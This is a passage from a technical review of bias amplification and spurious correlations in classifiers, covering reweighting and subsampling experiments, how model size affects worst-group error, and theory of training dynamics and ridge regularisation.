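If upweighting fails because a large model can fit every training example, preventing a perfect fit should make upweighting work again. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by raising the L2 penalty to λ = 0.1 from their usual weak setting or from almost nothing. Worst-group error fell in large upweighted models, but average error rose. Small models changed little.

The penalty did not remove the size effect everywhere. At λ = 0.1, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA, while larger models did better on Waterbirds. The CelebA models with the stronger penalty were also trained at a learning rate 100 times lower, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. This problem does not affect the Waterbirds results.

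Without upweighting, a stronger penalty did not help the worst group. Hall and colleagues also trained without upweighting, but found that increasing weight decay from a low value reduced amplification. These results are compatible because errors on matching images offset errors on conflicting ones in the amplification score, but not in the worst group's error rate.

### Subsampling and upweighting

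The memorisation argument is a reason to discard majority examples, because a model that follows the core feature would then have fewer examples to memorise. If the artificial dataset kept only 300 of its 2,700 majority examples, that model would have to memorise about 95 examples, while a model that followed the spurious feature would still have to memorise 300.

Sagawa and colleagues cut every combination to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the CelebA training images and 4.6% of those in Waterbirds. Larger models then had lower average error and lower worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small upweighted network. Their average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%, well above the 4.6% of a large network trained on all the data without upweighting, so the improvement for blond men came with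 a considerable loss of overall accuracy.

Idrissi and colleagues found that the advantage of subsampling over reweighting depends on regularisation. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA and Waterbirds, and the 2018 language model BERT on two text datasets. They reweighted by showing the network minority examples more often, which on average has the same effect on the loss as upweighting them. With careful tuning, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% for subsampling and 78.4% for reweighting. Without early stopping or strong weight decay, it fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and 12 points for reweighting.

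Tuning also required group labels for the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, subsampling lost 10.4 points and reweighting lost 17.2. A developer who can't label the groups may therefore benefit much less from either method.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced only the classes, which doesn't require group labels. Upweighting the rarer class caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during long training runs on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They attribute this to overfitting on the few minority examples within the rarer class.

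On Waterbirds, subsampling removed many landbirds, including some of the few shown on water, and reduced worst-group accuracy. It can also discard useful data when a model is too small to fit all the training data. For networks in which only the last layer is retrained, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) shows that well-chosen loss weights beat subsampling when there are more training examples than parameters to train, although it measures error on the worst class, not the worst group.

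### Did the size effect hold?

Later experiments do not support a general rule that larger networks do worse on minority groups. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several families of image networks and of BERT, training all models to convergence without upweighting. Larger size did not increase worst-group error in any setting. For networks trained from scratch, worst-group error stayed about the same as size increased. Larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with contradiction, but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained 152-layer ResNet was about 18% lower than that of an 18-layer one.

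This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size did no harm without upweighting. But it shows that their result is a poor reason to avoid a large pretrained network when group labels are unavailable. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a theoretical analysis of regression, likewise found that increasing model size generally improves performance on minority groups or leaves it stable.

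LaBonte and colleagues came closer to testing the original claim, because they varied both model size and the method of balancing the classes. They fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points where they could fit all the training data and by up to 40 points where they couldn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing the size made no difference or reduced worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments. Larger size could therefore also do harm in pretrained models, but only under some training procedures.

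A large network with a high worst-group error may still have learned the features it needs. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) took networks trained in the ordinary way and either retrained only the last layer, for example on a subsample, or set a different decision threshold for each group. They found that larger networks could have a lower worst-group error after these corrections. Much of the problem was therefore in how the last layer used the features.

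Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this kind of correction works. Retraining the last layer brought no improvement when the retraining data had the same imbalance as the original training set, but a large improvement when the groups were better balanced. This fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that the majority fraction determines whether increasing network size is harmful.

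In results from 2026, larger pretrained models mostly did better on Waterbirds. *A²* (2026) compares two versions of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Worst-group accuracy was 78.7% with 21 million parameters and 94.9% with 1.1 billion. Both figures are for images cropped to the centre, where Waterbirds tends to place the bird, so they may be lower on uncropped images. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.0% between the smallest and largest versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. That comparison used a method for removing the influence of the background.

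*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* reports that, across 194 models, size had a correlation of 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. In 26 comparisons that varied only the size of the image network, the larger model was on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with worst-group accuracy rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13.

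These models classified the images without training on CelebA or UrbanCars, so they could not have memorised exceptions in those training sets in the way Sagawa and colleagues describe. Any harm from the models' size must have another cause, such as correlations in their web training data.

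## Theory of small samples and of training time

Two mathematical models help to explain the results on training-set size and training time. In each, one can calculate the best possible classifier and compare it with a trained one. The comparison shows how much of the bias amplification better training would have avoided, whereas an experiment can measure only the total. Both models are much simpler than the networks in the experiments, and neither uses the directional measure.

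### Overprediction that no training can remove

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, studied classifiers with two classes and no groups. They define bias amplification as

B = E[h(x) − y]

where y is the true class (0 or 1), h(x) is the predicted class and E is the average over all examples. B is therefore the share of examples that the model assigns to class 1, minus the share that really belong there. If 75% of examples are in class 1 and the model predicts class 1 for 85%, B is 0.10. "Overprediction" is a clearer name for this quantity, since it involves no groups.

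Their first result gives the overprediction of the best possible classifier on idealised data. The features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same spread in both classes and no correlation between features within a class. Two numbers then determine B. One is p, the share of the larger class, and the other is D, the distance between the class means measured in standard deviations. Their Proposition 1 states that

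B = 1 − p − (1 − p)·Φ(β + D/2) − p·Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The first Φ term is the share of the smaller class that the classifier labels correctly, and the second is the share of the larger class that it wrongly assigns to the smaller one.

Take a 75% majority and class means half a standard deviation apart. Then β = −ln(3)/0.5 ≈ −2.20, and the two Φ terms are 0.026 and 0.007. This gives

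B ≈ 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.026 − 0.75 × 0.007 ≈ 0.24

The best possible classifier predicts the larger class for about 99% of examples, although only 75% belong to it. Before the classifier uses any features, the odds are three to one in favour of the larger class, and features that overlap this much rarely reverse those odds. Overprediction shrinks quickly as the separation between the classes increases.

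| Distance between class means (D) | B | Share predicted to be in the 75% class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 76% |

At D = 0.5, the best classifier is right 75.1% of the time. Moving its decision threshold until it predicts the larger class for 75% of examples would remove the overprediction and let it recognise 38% of the smaller class instead of 3%, but its accuracy would fall to 68.8%. Accuracy falls because each example whose prediction changes more probably belongs to the larger class, so the changes are wrong more often than right. Some people may still prefer the second classifier, especially if missing the smaller class has serious consequences. The overprediction is unavoidable only when the goal is the highest accuracy from these features, and better features would reduce it.

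Leino and colleagues tested the formula on four public datasets using Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that makes the same assumptions about the data. The table adds the formula's values for each dataset.

| Dataset | D | Share of larger class | B from the formula | B measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1.87 | 56% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Breast cancer | 1.81 | 63% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Drug consumption | 0.86 | 78% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
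| Diabetes | 1.15 | 66% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The agreement is rough but reasonable for real data. The drug-consumption classifier was right 75.6% of the time, less than the 78% it would have scored by always predicting the larger class. It was therefore not the best possible classifier, and the formula need not fit it closely.

The same calculation can give directional amplification when a classifier can detect the group, as in the earlier example with two cues. In the planted-bias experiments at ε = 0.3, 80% of each group belongs to its majority class. If a classifier detects inversion perfectly and its other features separate the classes by D = 1, it is most accurate when it overpredicts each group's majority class by 0.14. The two overpredictions cancel across the whole dataset, so B is zero, but the directional score is 0.14 out of a possible 0.20.

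### Overprediction from too few examples

When the two classes are equally common, the formula gives B = 0 for any D. Any overprediction on such data is therefore avoidable. Leino and colleagues found that logistic regression can still overpredict when trained with stochastic gradient descent on few examples.

They demonstrated this with artificial data in which most features favour one class. One strong feature has a higher mean in class 1, and another has a higher mean in class 0. The remaining features all have a higher mean in class 1, but they are weak, meaning that each varies so much within each class that it predicts the class poorly on its own. The best classifier weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. A strong feature with a variance of 1 gets a weight of size 1, and a weak feature with a variance of 10 gets 0.1. With little training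 data, gradient descent gives the weak features more weight than the best classifier does.

Small excesses in the weights matter because they all favour the same class. Suppose 256 weak features each get a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.1. Each feature averages 0.5 over the whole dataset, so the excess adds 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 to the average score for class 1. Lowering the intercept, the constant term in the score, could cancel this. If the intercept doesn't fall far enough, the classifier predicts class 1 too often.

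Leino and colleagues trained classifiers on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and averaged each experiment over 100 runs. Overprediction and the excess weight on weak features both increased with the number of those features and decreased with training-set size. An uneven number of features was not enough to cause overprediction. With 256 features, it appeared only when their variance was high enough, and larger training sets raised the variance needed. At still higher variances, overprediction declined because the features became so uninformative that the classifier gave them little weight.

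The effect can be large. With 1,000 weak features of variance 3 and equally common classes, B was 0.24 and accuracy was 74.9%, so almost all the errors must have been class 0 examples labelled as class 1, which is about half of that class. The best possible classifier would make almost no mistakes on these data, because 1,000 weak features together separate the classes very clearly.

Overprediction depends on the training algorithm as well as the amount of data. Classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent overpredicted by similar amounts whichever loss they used. Logistic regression trained with L-BFGS, which also uses information about the curvature of the loss, overpredicted less and in fewer settings. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, overpredicted little with its usual solver, but as much as logistic regression when both were trained with stochastic gradient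 descent.

To test whether the overprediction was avoidable on real data, Leino and colleagues kept only the features with the most influence on a trained model's output. On the prostate dataset, where 51% of examples were in the larger class, this reduced B from 0.47 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%. They also treated the last layer of a deep network as a linear classifier. When the network predicted whether CelebA faces were labelled "attractive", B fell from 0.077 to 0.002 and accuracy rose slightly. Since accuracy didn't fall in either case, the overprediction they removed was avoidable.

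An L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero, was less reliable. It reduced B from 0.24 to 0.06 on the artificial data, but accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.4%. On the colon dataset, it raised B from 0.23 to 0.36, while accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.5%. A classifier that always predicted the larger class would also have a B of 0.36 and an accuracy of 64.5%, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that a penalty has corrected the bias.

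Having few examples per feature can also distort logistic regression without causing overprediction. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, found that with 4,000 examples and 800 features, the fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average. If every weight and the intercept grow by the same factor, the model becomes overconfident but, as with temperature scaling, its predicted classes don't change. Overprediction requires the weak features to gain too much weight relative to the strong ones or the intercept.

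A similar change in the relative importance of features can occur without gradient descent. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2024) reports that reducing the amount of data narrowed the gap in importance between strong and weak features in random forests, which combine many decision trees. The result concerns feature importance, not overprediction, but it suggests that small samples contribute to the problem whatever the training algorithm.

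### Why small planted-bias datasets show little amplification

Leino and colleagues found the most overprediction with the least data, while Hall and colleagues measured low amplification on their smallest training sets. Both findings can be true because the two measures respond to different errors, as this invented example at ε = 0.3 shows.

| | Non-inverted images, positive | Inverted images, positive | B | Directional amplification |
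|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 80% | 20% | | |
| Model that favours the positive class | 90% | 30% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model that favours each group's usual class | 85% | 15% | 0 | 0.05 |

A general preference for one class strengthens the bias in one group and weakens it equally in the other, so the directional measure is zero. A small training set could produce a strong preference of this kind that would not show up in Hall and colleagues' measure.

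Their design also makes such a preference less likely to be consistent, because they averaged over 20 random sortings of the object categories. There is no reason to expect most weak features to favour the positive class every time. Inversion is a strong signal, so if scarce data shifts weight from strong features to weak ones, it could reduce a network's reliance on inversion. That would fit Hall and colleagues' suggestion that networks trained on few images fail to learn the planted bias. Neither study tested this connection.

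### Two signals learned at different speeds

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, derived exact equations for how a linear classifier changes during training. Their data come from two groups, each with a Gaussian distribution and its own linear rule for the labels. The classifier trains by stochastic gradient descent on the squared difference between its output and the label, and it uses each example only once. The equations become exact as the number of input features grows. They use these quantities:

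- ρ is the first group's share of the data, and 1 − ρ is the second's.
- v is the squared distance of each group's centre from the origin. The two centres lie in opposite directions.
- Δ is the variance within a group, which can differ between the groups.
- η is twice the learning rate.
- t is training time, counted as the number of examples seen divided by the number of input features.

In the simplest case, a spurious correlation is the only difference between the groups. They are equally large, have the same variance and follow the same rule, but most examples in one group are positive and most in the other are negative. A classifier can therefore get most labels right by identifying each example's group, which makes the line between the group centres a spurious direction.

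The classifier learns this direction and the true rule at different speeds. Each has a timescale, the time in which the remaining distance to the final value shrinks by about 63%:

- for the spurious direction, 1/(η(v + Δ))
- for the true rule, 1/(ηΔ)

Jain and colleagues give an example with v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, in which group membership alone gives the right label 90% of the time. The timescale is 1/(0.5 × 16.1) ≈ 0.12 for the spurious direction and 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 for the true rule. With 1,000 input features, these correspond to about 124 and 20,000 examples.

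The classifier learns the spurious direction faster because gradient descent learns fastest where the inputs vary most. The distance between the groups adds v to the variance in that direction, making it v + Δ, compared with Δ in other directions. Changing the learning rate speeds up or slows down learning of the spurious direction and the true rule by the same factor. The ratio of their speeds stays at (v + Δ)/Δ = 161, so a lower learning rate would not help the classifier learn the true rule first.

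The classifier at first aligns almost entirely with the spurious direction and later almost entirely with the true rule. According to the equations, its weight along the spurious direction reaches a final value early and stays there, so it doesn't unlearn that signal, but its weights for the true rule keep growing until they outweigh it.

This agrees with Hall and colleagues' measurements, in which amplification was strong early in training and later declined. However, the model cannot reproduce their experiment with class and group swapped, in which networks dampened the bias early on, because v cannot be negative and the spurious direction is therefore always the faster one.

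### Three phases and the crossing of the error curves

Jain and colleagues then allowed the groups to differ in size, variance and labelling rule, and measured the gap between the groups' average squared errors. This gap has no baseline from the labels or from separately trained models, so it shows which group a classifier favours at a given time, but not whether the classifier amplifies a bias.

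If both groups are centred at the origin, neither the distance between them nor class imbalance has an effect. When their rules are similar, the classifier at first improves faster on the group with the higher variance, by a factor close to the ratio of the standard deviations. With a small learning rate, the classifier ends up favouring the group with the larger product of size and standard deviation.

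In one example, the first group makes up 80% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, and the second makes up 20% and has a variance of 1. The second group improves about three times as fast at first (√10 ≈ 3.2). The product of data share and standard deviation is 0.8 × 0.32 ≈ 0.25 for the first group and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the second, so the first group eventually has the lower error and the two error curves cross. With these variances, the first group has the larger product only if it makes up more than about 76% of the data.

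Part of the crossing comes from the size of the classifier's weights. The squared size that minimises a single group's error is 2/(πΔ), or about 0.64 for the second group and 6.4 for the first. The weights start small and grow past the second group's best size towards the first's. The second group's error then rises while the first group's keeps falling.

When a group is centred at the origin, making all the weights larger changes the squared error but not the predicted classes. If the weights also start near zero, the equations imply that the classifier's alignments with the two rules grow in fixed proportion to each other, so the same group has the more accurate class predictions throughout training. The crossing then occurs only in squared error, and a person affected by the predictions would not notice it.

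When the group centres are apart, class imbalance adds an earlier phase. In Jain and colleagues' example, where v is 100, the curves cross twice.

| Phase | What decides which group is favoured | First group | Second group | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class imbalance within the groups, together with their size | 67% positive, 75% of the data | 56% positive, 25% of the data | First |
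| 2 | Variance | 0.1 | 0.5 | Second |
| 3 | Size × standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.18 | First |

Both groups in this example are mostly positive, but their centres lie in opposite directions. A classifier that learns to label examples near one centre positive will therefore tend to label those near the other negative. It settles on the direction that fits the larger and more imbalanced group. This first phase has a timescale of about 0.3, compared with about 84 for the size of the weights and about 167 for learning the rules, so it ends very early.

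Other analyses also predict that predictions on some examples get worse at the start of training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, this happens to conflicting examples under the same condition that makes the model learn the group signal first. If the group signal is twice as strong as the class signal and ε is 0.4, the score for the correct class initially rises on matching examples and falls on conflicting ones, with the changes in the ratio 2.6 to −0.6. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) describes a similar early decline for rare classes, even without a spurious correlation.

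### Tests on images

Jain and colleagues tested the predictions on MNIST with a small two-layer network. The digits 0–4 formed one group and 5–9 the other, and the network had to detect whether a digit was rotated. They changed each group's variance by making its images brighter or dimmer. When the brighter group made up only 10% of the data, the network favoured it at first and the larger, dimmer group later. When they also made rotation more common in one group than in the other, another phase appeared before these two and the curves crossed twice, as the theory predicts.

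The CIFAR-10 experiment used two groups of four categories, two positive and two negative in each. The dimmer group needed more than half of the data to reach the same final error as the brighter one. It needed an even larger share when it contained the dimmest categories and the other group the brightest. When the dimmer group made up 80% of the data, the network first favoured the brighter group and later the dimmer one.

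Changing the groups' sizes made little difference until late in training. Someone who collects more examples from a badly served group and stops training early might therefore see no benefit and wrongly conclude that the extra data were useless.

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained a final layer on top of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 to predict one attribute of CelebA faces, and used a second attribute to define the groups. The groups' accuracy curves crossed for some pairs of attributes, such as when the model predicted "young" and blond hair defined the groups. This is better evidence of a practical effect than the linear model, where the curves that crossed were squared errors. But they chose these pairs to illustrate crossing, averaged only four runs for each, and found no crossing in several other pairs. The experiment shows that the favoured group can change during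 training on real photographs, but it does not establish how often this happens.

Two-layer networks trained on artificial data with separated groups also showed the double crossing, both in the loss and in the share of misclassified examples. It persisted in networks with two to five layers and 2 to 1,024 hidden units, and with the Adam optimiser. Strong weight decay changed the last phase, so that the network ended up favouring the higher-variance group, because that group does better when the weights are small.

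### What a linear one-pass model leaves out

In the linear model, the time needed to learn the true rule is 1/(ηΔ), however few examples break the spurious correlation. LaBonte and Muthukumar found a different result for a two-layer network with a logistic loss. This loss is already small for examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently. Once the network relies on the group, matching examples therefore contribute little to further learning. For a single idealised unit of the network, the class signal then grows at a rate of

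2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

where λ is the share of conflicting examples. The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so the class signal takes more than four times as long to grow by the same factor.

They also proved that the network can fail to learn the class within the usual amount of training. If conflicting examples become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on matching examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the class without the group signal. The later correction in Jain and colleagues' model is therefore not guaranteed in a nonlinear network.

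*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports, from both experiments and theory, that stronger spurious correlations and simpler spurious features slowed the learning of the real features. The networks kept the spurious features even after they had fully learned the real ones. They did not always learn the two in separate phases, so dividing training into an early biased period and a later corrected one may be too simple.

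Bachoc and colleagues avoided assuming linearity by comparing the total loss with the loss on the majority alone. When the minority is small and contributes little to the loss, every solution for the full data lies close to a solution that ignores the minority. They illustrated the consequence with a one-weight model. The majority's loss is lowest at 0, and the minority's, which counts 1% as much, is lowest at c. Starting from −2c with steps of size 0.01, gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach the majority's solution and about 450 more to cover 99% of the short remaining distance to the solution with the lowest total loss.

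They found a similar pattern in an 18-layer ResNet trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with about 3% of the images in the minority. They trained it first on the majority alone, then on all the data. The weights moved by only 0.6% of their total size, but this took 469 epochs on average. A training loss that has almost stopped falling is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned what distinguishes a small group. Their bounds give only minimum times, so they don't guarantee that longer training will succeed.

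Using each example only once also rules out memorisation, which You and colleagues linked to a few channels of a trained network. It also means that training time can't be varied separately from the number of examples, whereas Hall and colleagues could change the number of examples while holding the number of updates fixed. Because Jain and colleagues keep the learning rate constant, their equations can't explain the small rises in amplification after each learning-rate drop. Subramonian and colleagues instead study models trained on a fixed dataset, using the strength of a ridge penalty as a stand-in for training time.

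## Theory of regularisation and model size

When a model trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset, its number of parameters and weight penalty can both affect how much it relies on the group. Ridge regression and random-features models are simple enough that these effects can be calculated exactly.

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. Training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average squared error. Ridge regression adds a weight-decay penalty, λ · ‖θ‖², to this error. Because the penalty squares the weights, it favours several moderate weights over one large one. If two inputs are identical, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 0, but with half the penalty.

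Linear regression has one weight per input variable, so its size can't change unless the number of variables does. A random-features model can have any number of parameters for the same data. It resembles a two-layer network with a frozen first layer, which computes random weighted sums of the inputs and usually passes each through a nonlinear function. Training fits only the weights that combine this layer's outputs, again by ridge regression. Unlike the networks in the experiments, the model therefore can't learn new features.

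### How a penalty increases reliance on a spurious feature

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, split each input into a core feature x, which determines the label apart from random noise, and a spurious feature y, which correlates with x but does not itself affect the label. In a photograph of a boat, x might be the boat and y the blue background.

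To measure reliance on the background, they keep it and replace the boat with an unrelated object x̃, such as a truck. If g is the original label and f the model's output, their measure is

C = Cov( f(x̃, y), g )

The new object carries no information about the old label, so any covariance must come from the background. C is zero if the model ignores the background. C doesn't measure bias amplification, because it has no baseline from the labels and uses the model's numerical output rather than its predicted class.

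Without a penalty, and with at least as many examples as inputs, C is zero on average. Linear regression recovers the true weights plus an error caused by label noise. The true weights on the background are zero, and the errors average to zero over repeated draws of the noise. In a single dataset C can differ from zero, but it is close to zero when examples greatly outnumber inputs.

With a penalty, C is generally not zero. For large datasets, Bombari and Mondelli proved that it is close to

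θ*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ*

Here θ* holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps the spurious inputs and sets the rest to zero. The effective penalty τ is somewhat larger than λ, because limited data acts like an additional penalty. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, τ is at most 1.67 times λ.

The formula is easiest to follow with two features. Suppose x is +1 or −1 depending on which of two digits an image shows, y is +1 or −1 depending on its colour, and their correlation is α. The formula becomes

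C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

The table gives the results for α = 0.5.

| Effective penalty τ | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Colour weight ÷ digit weight | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.026 |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.021 |

A penalty shrinks the weight on the digit, so the digit no longer explains the whole label. Colour can explain some of what is left, and a small weight on colour adds very little to the penalty. C peaks at τ = √(1 − α²), which is 0.87 here. With a correlation of 0.9, C reaches a higher peak of 0.28 at a weaker penalty, τ = 0.44.

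C falls again under a very strong penalty because all the weights shrink towards zero. But the ratio of the weight on colour to the weight on the digit keeps rising and approaches α. A low C at a strong penalty therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned to ignore colour.

The result also depends on whether the model has to choose a class. In this example the digit always has the larger weight, so a classifier that used only the sign of the output would follow the digit at every penalty, and its directional amplification would be zero even where C is highest. If the digit were harder to read, the growing relative weight on colour could change some predicted classes, and amplification could increase while C fell.

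C also depends on how simple the spurious feature is. Bombari and Mondelli call a feature simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a background that is mostly one colour. They varied this by adding noise to the outer part of CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks. More noise made the background less simple and reduced C. Similarly, in the blending experiment by Hall and colleagues, making the group harder to see reduced amplification.

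### When a penalty helps instead

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a case in which leaving out the penalty is the greater risk for linear probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a neural network's internal activations. Some directions in those activations barely vary and don't encode the property, but may still covary with it slightly in the training sample. Ordinary regression divides this covariance by the direction's variance, so a very small variance can produce a very large weight.

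For example, a sample covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing. If that constant is 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.01.

Bombari and Mondelli exclude this case by assuming that the inputs vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Whether a penalty reduces reliance on a spurious feature therefore depends partly on how much that feature varies. A penalty suppresses weak accidental signals but can increase the use of a strong signal that correlates with the core feature. The group signal in the planted-bias experiments is closer to the second kind, because inversion changes the whole image.

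### Why the most accurate penalty leaves some reliance

Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and uncorrelated core inputs of equal variance, the penalty that gives the lowest test loss (the average loss on new data from the same source) lies in a range where C is above zero and increases with the penalty.

A small penalty makes the fitted weights less sensitive to noisy labels. It also pulls them away from their true values, but this adds very little to the test loss at first, because the added loss grows with the square of the penalty. Test loss therefore falls as the penalty rises from zero. With plenty of data, label noise has little effect on the weights, so the best penalty is small. C peaks only when the penalty is large enough to be comparable to the variance of the inputs.

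Suppose there are 400 copies of the digit-and-colour pair with α = 0.5, and only one of the core features determines the label. With 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, their formulas give the lowest test loss at λ ≈ 0.1, where C is 0.035. C peaks at λ ≈ 0.7. Choosing the penalty by test loss reduces the loss from 0.42 to 0.38 but raises C from zero to about half its maximum.

Relying somewhat on the background is useful if boats in the test data also tend to appear on blue backgrounds, but harmful if objects and backgrounds are unrelated. If the output and the label both have a variance of 1, a C of 0.6 implies an average squared error of at least 0.4 on images where objects and backgrounds are unrelated.

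This suggests weakening the penalty to reduce reliance on the spurious feature, whereas Hall and colleagues reduced amplification by setting weight decay slightly above the value that gave the best accuracy. The two results concern different quantities, and weight decay in their networks may have worked partly by changing the effective learning rate. The theory is therefore a poor guide to whether to raise or lower weight decay in a ResNet.

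### The penalty built into wide models

Linear regression can avoid the spurious feature by using no penalty, but a very wide random-features model can't. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, when a model has many more random features than training examples, its predictions are nearly the same as those of a linear ridge regression with penalty

λ̃ = (2d / μ₁²) · (μ̃² / n + λ / p)

Here 2d is the number of inputs, n the number of examples and p the number of random features. The first layer's nonlinear function has a linear part of strength μ₁ and a nonlinear part of strength μ̃. The μ̃² term remains even when λ is zero, so the model has a built-in penalty.

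The nonlinear parts act much like the noise features in Sagawa and colleagues' analysis, because a wide model can use them to memorise part of each example's label. This leaves less for the linear part to fit, so it behaves as if it had a penalty.

With 800 inputs, 2,000 examples and the common tanh function, the built-in penalty is about 0.05. In the example with 400 pairs, this gives a C of about 0.02 without any explicit penalty. A function with a weaker nonlinear part has a built-in penalty of about 0.005 and a C close to zero.

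More data shrinks the built-in penalty. Ten times as many examples would reduce it to a tenth, and C in the example would fall to about 0.002. Making an already very wide model wider doesn't shrink the penalty, because it doesn't depend on p. The theorem explains why a wide model can rely on a spurious feature when a linear one does not, but it doesn't imply that reliance keeps growing with size.

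Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on the boat and truck images. C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty, as the theorem would suggest, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because these networks learned their first layer.

### Comparing joint and separate models

Subramonian and colleagues instead study whether training on two groups together widens the difference in their errors. Each group has its own input distribution, linear rule and amount of label noise. Like the difficulty amplification factor, k, their measure, ADD, divides the gap under joint training by the gap under separate training, so values above 1 mean amplification. ADD uses test error, the average squared distance from the noiseless label, whereas k uses accuracy. ADD also ignores which group has the larger error, so it stays at 1 if joint training reverses the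 gap without changing its size.

Model size is varied through ψ, the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples. In simulations with balanced groups, 300 inputs and 400 examples, ADD was generally above 1 (amplification) when ψ was above 1, and below 1 (dampening) when ψ was below 1. Weakening the regularisation penalty strengthened both effects until they levelled off. When ψ was close to 1, weakening the penalty first produced dampening and then amplification.

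Under a strong penalty, ADD was close to 1 at every model size, meaning there was little amplification or dampening of bias. The paper treats the penalty λ as a stand-in for training time t, with λ = 1/t, which suggests the same result after short training.

This model's first layer is linear, so extra parameters beyond the number of inputs don't let it compute anything new. With 300 inputs, even a very wide joint model can't fit 400 noisy labels exactly, whereas the separate models can fit theirs because each has only 200 examples. The "overparameterised" joint models in these simulations (ψ above 1) therefore differ from networks that can memorise their training data.

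Subramonian and colleagues suggest choosing a penalty or training time by weighing validation error against ADD. For two groups, this requires training three models for each candidate setting. The theory can narrow the search, because away from ψ = 1 the best value for ADD usually lies at one end of the range. But an ADD near 1 under a very strong penalty isn't useful if the model predicts badly for everyone.

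### Peaks at particular model sizes

Some of the largest changes in ADD occur near an interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit every training example. At this size, fitting the noise in the labels can require very large weights, so test error rises sharply. Larger models can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a fit with smaller weights, so error falls again. Researchers call this rise and fall double descent.

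Joint and separate models reach their thresholds at different sizes. Suppose there are 400 examples, 200 from each group, and more than 400 inputs. The separate models reach their threshold at 200 parameters, where the gap between them is large and ADD is low. The joint model reaches its threshold at 400 parameters, where ADD peaks. Part of this pattern arises because each separate model is trained on half as much data as the joint model.

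Subramonian and colleagues argue that double descent doesn't explain all of their results. When there are more inputs than examples, for instance, ADD stays above 1 in models far wider than the threshold. It stays especially high when the number of inputs is close to the number of examples.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, found that differences between groups can create extra peaks in error. In their main example, both groups follow the same rule and have no label noise, but one group's inputs are much smaller, as might happen if two hospitals recorded the same measurements in different units. If 300 of 1,000 examples come from the group with larger inputs, and each example has more than 1,000 inputs, error peaks near 300 parameters and again at 1,000.

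The first peak occurs because the group with larger inputs dominates the squared error. At 300 parameters, the model can only just fit that group. Adding more groups with very different scales adds more peaks. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also found the predicted behaviour in experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10.

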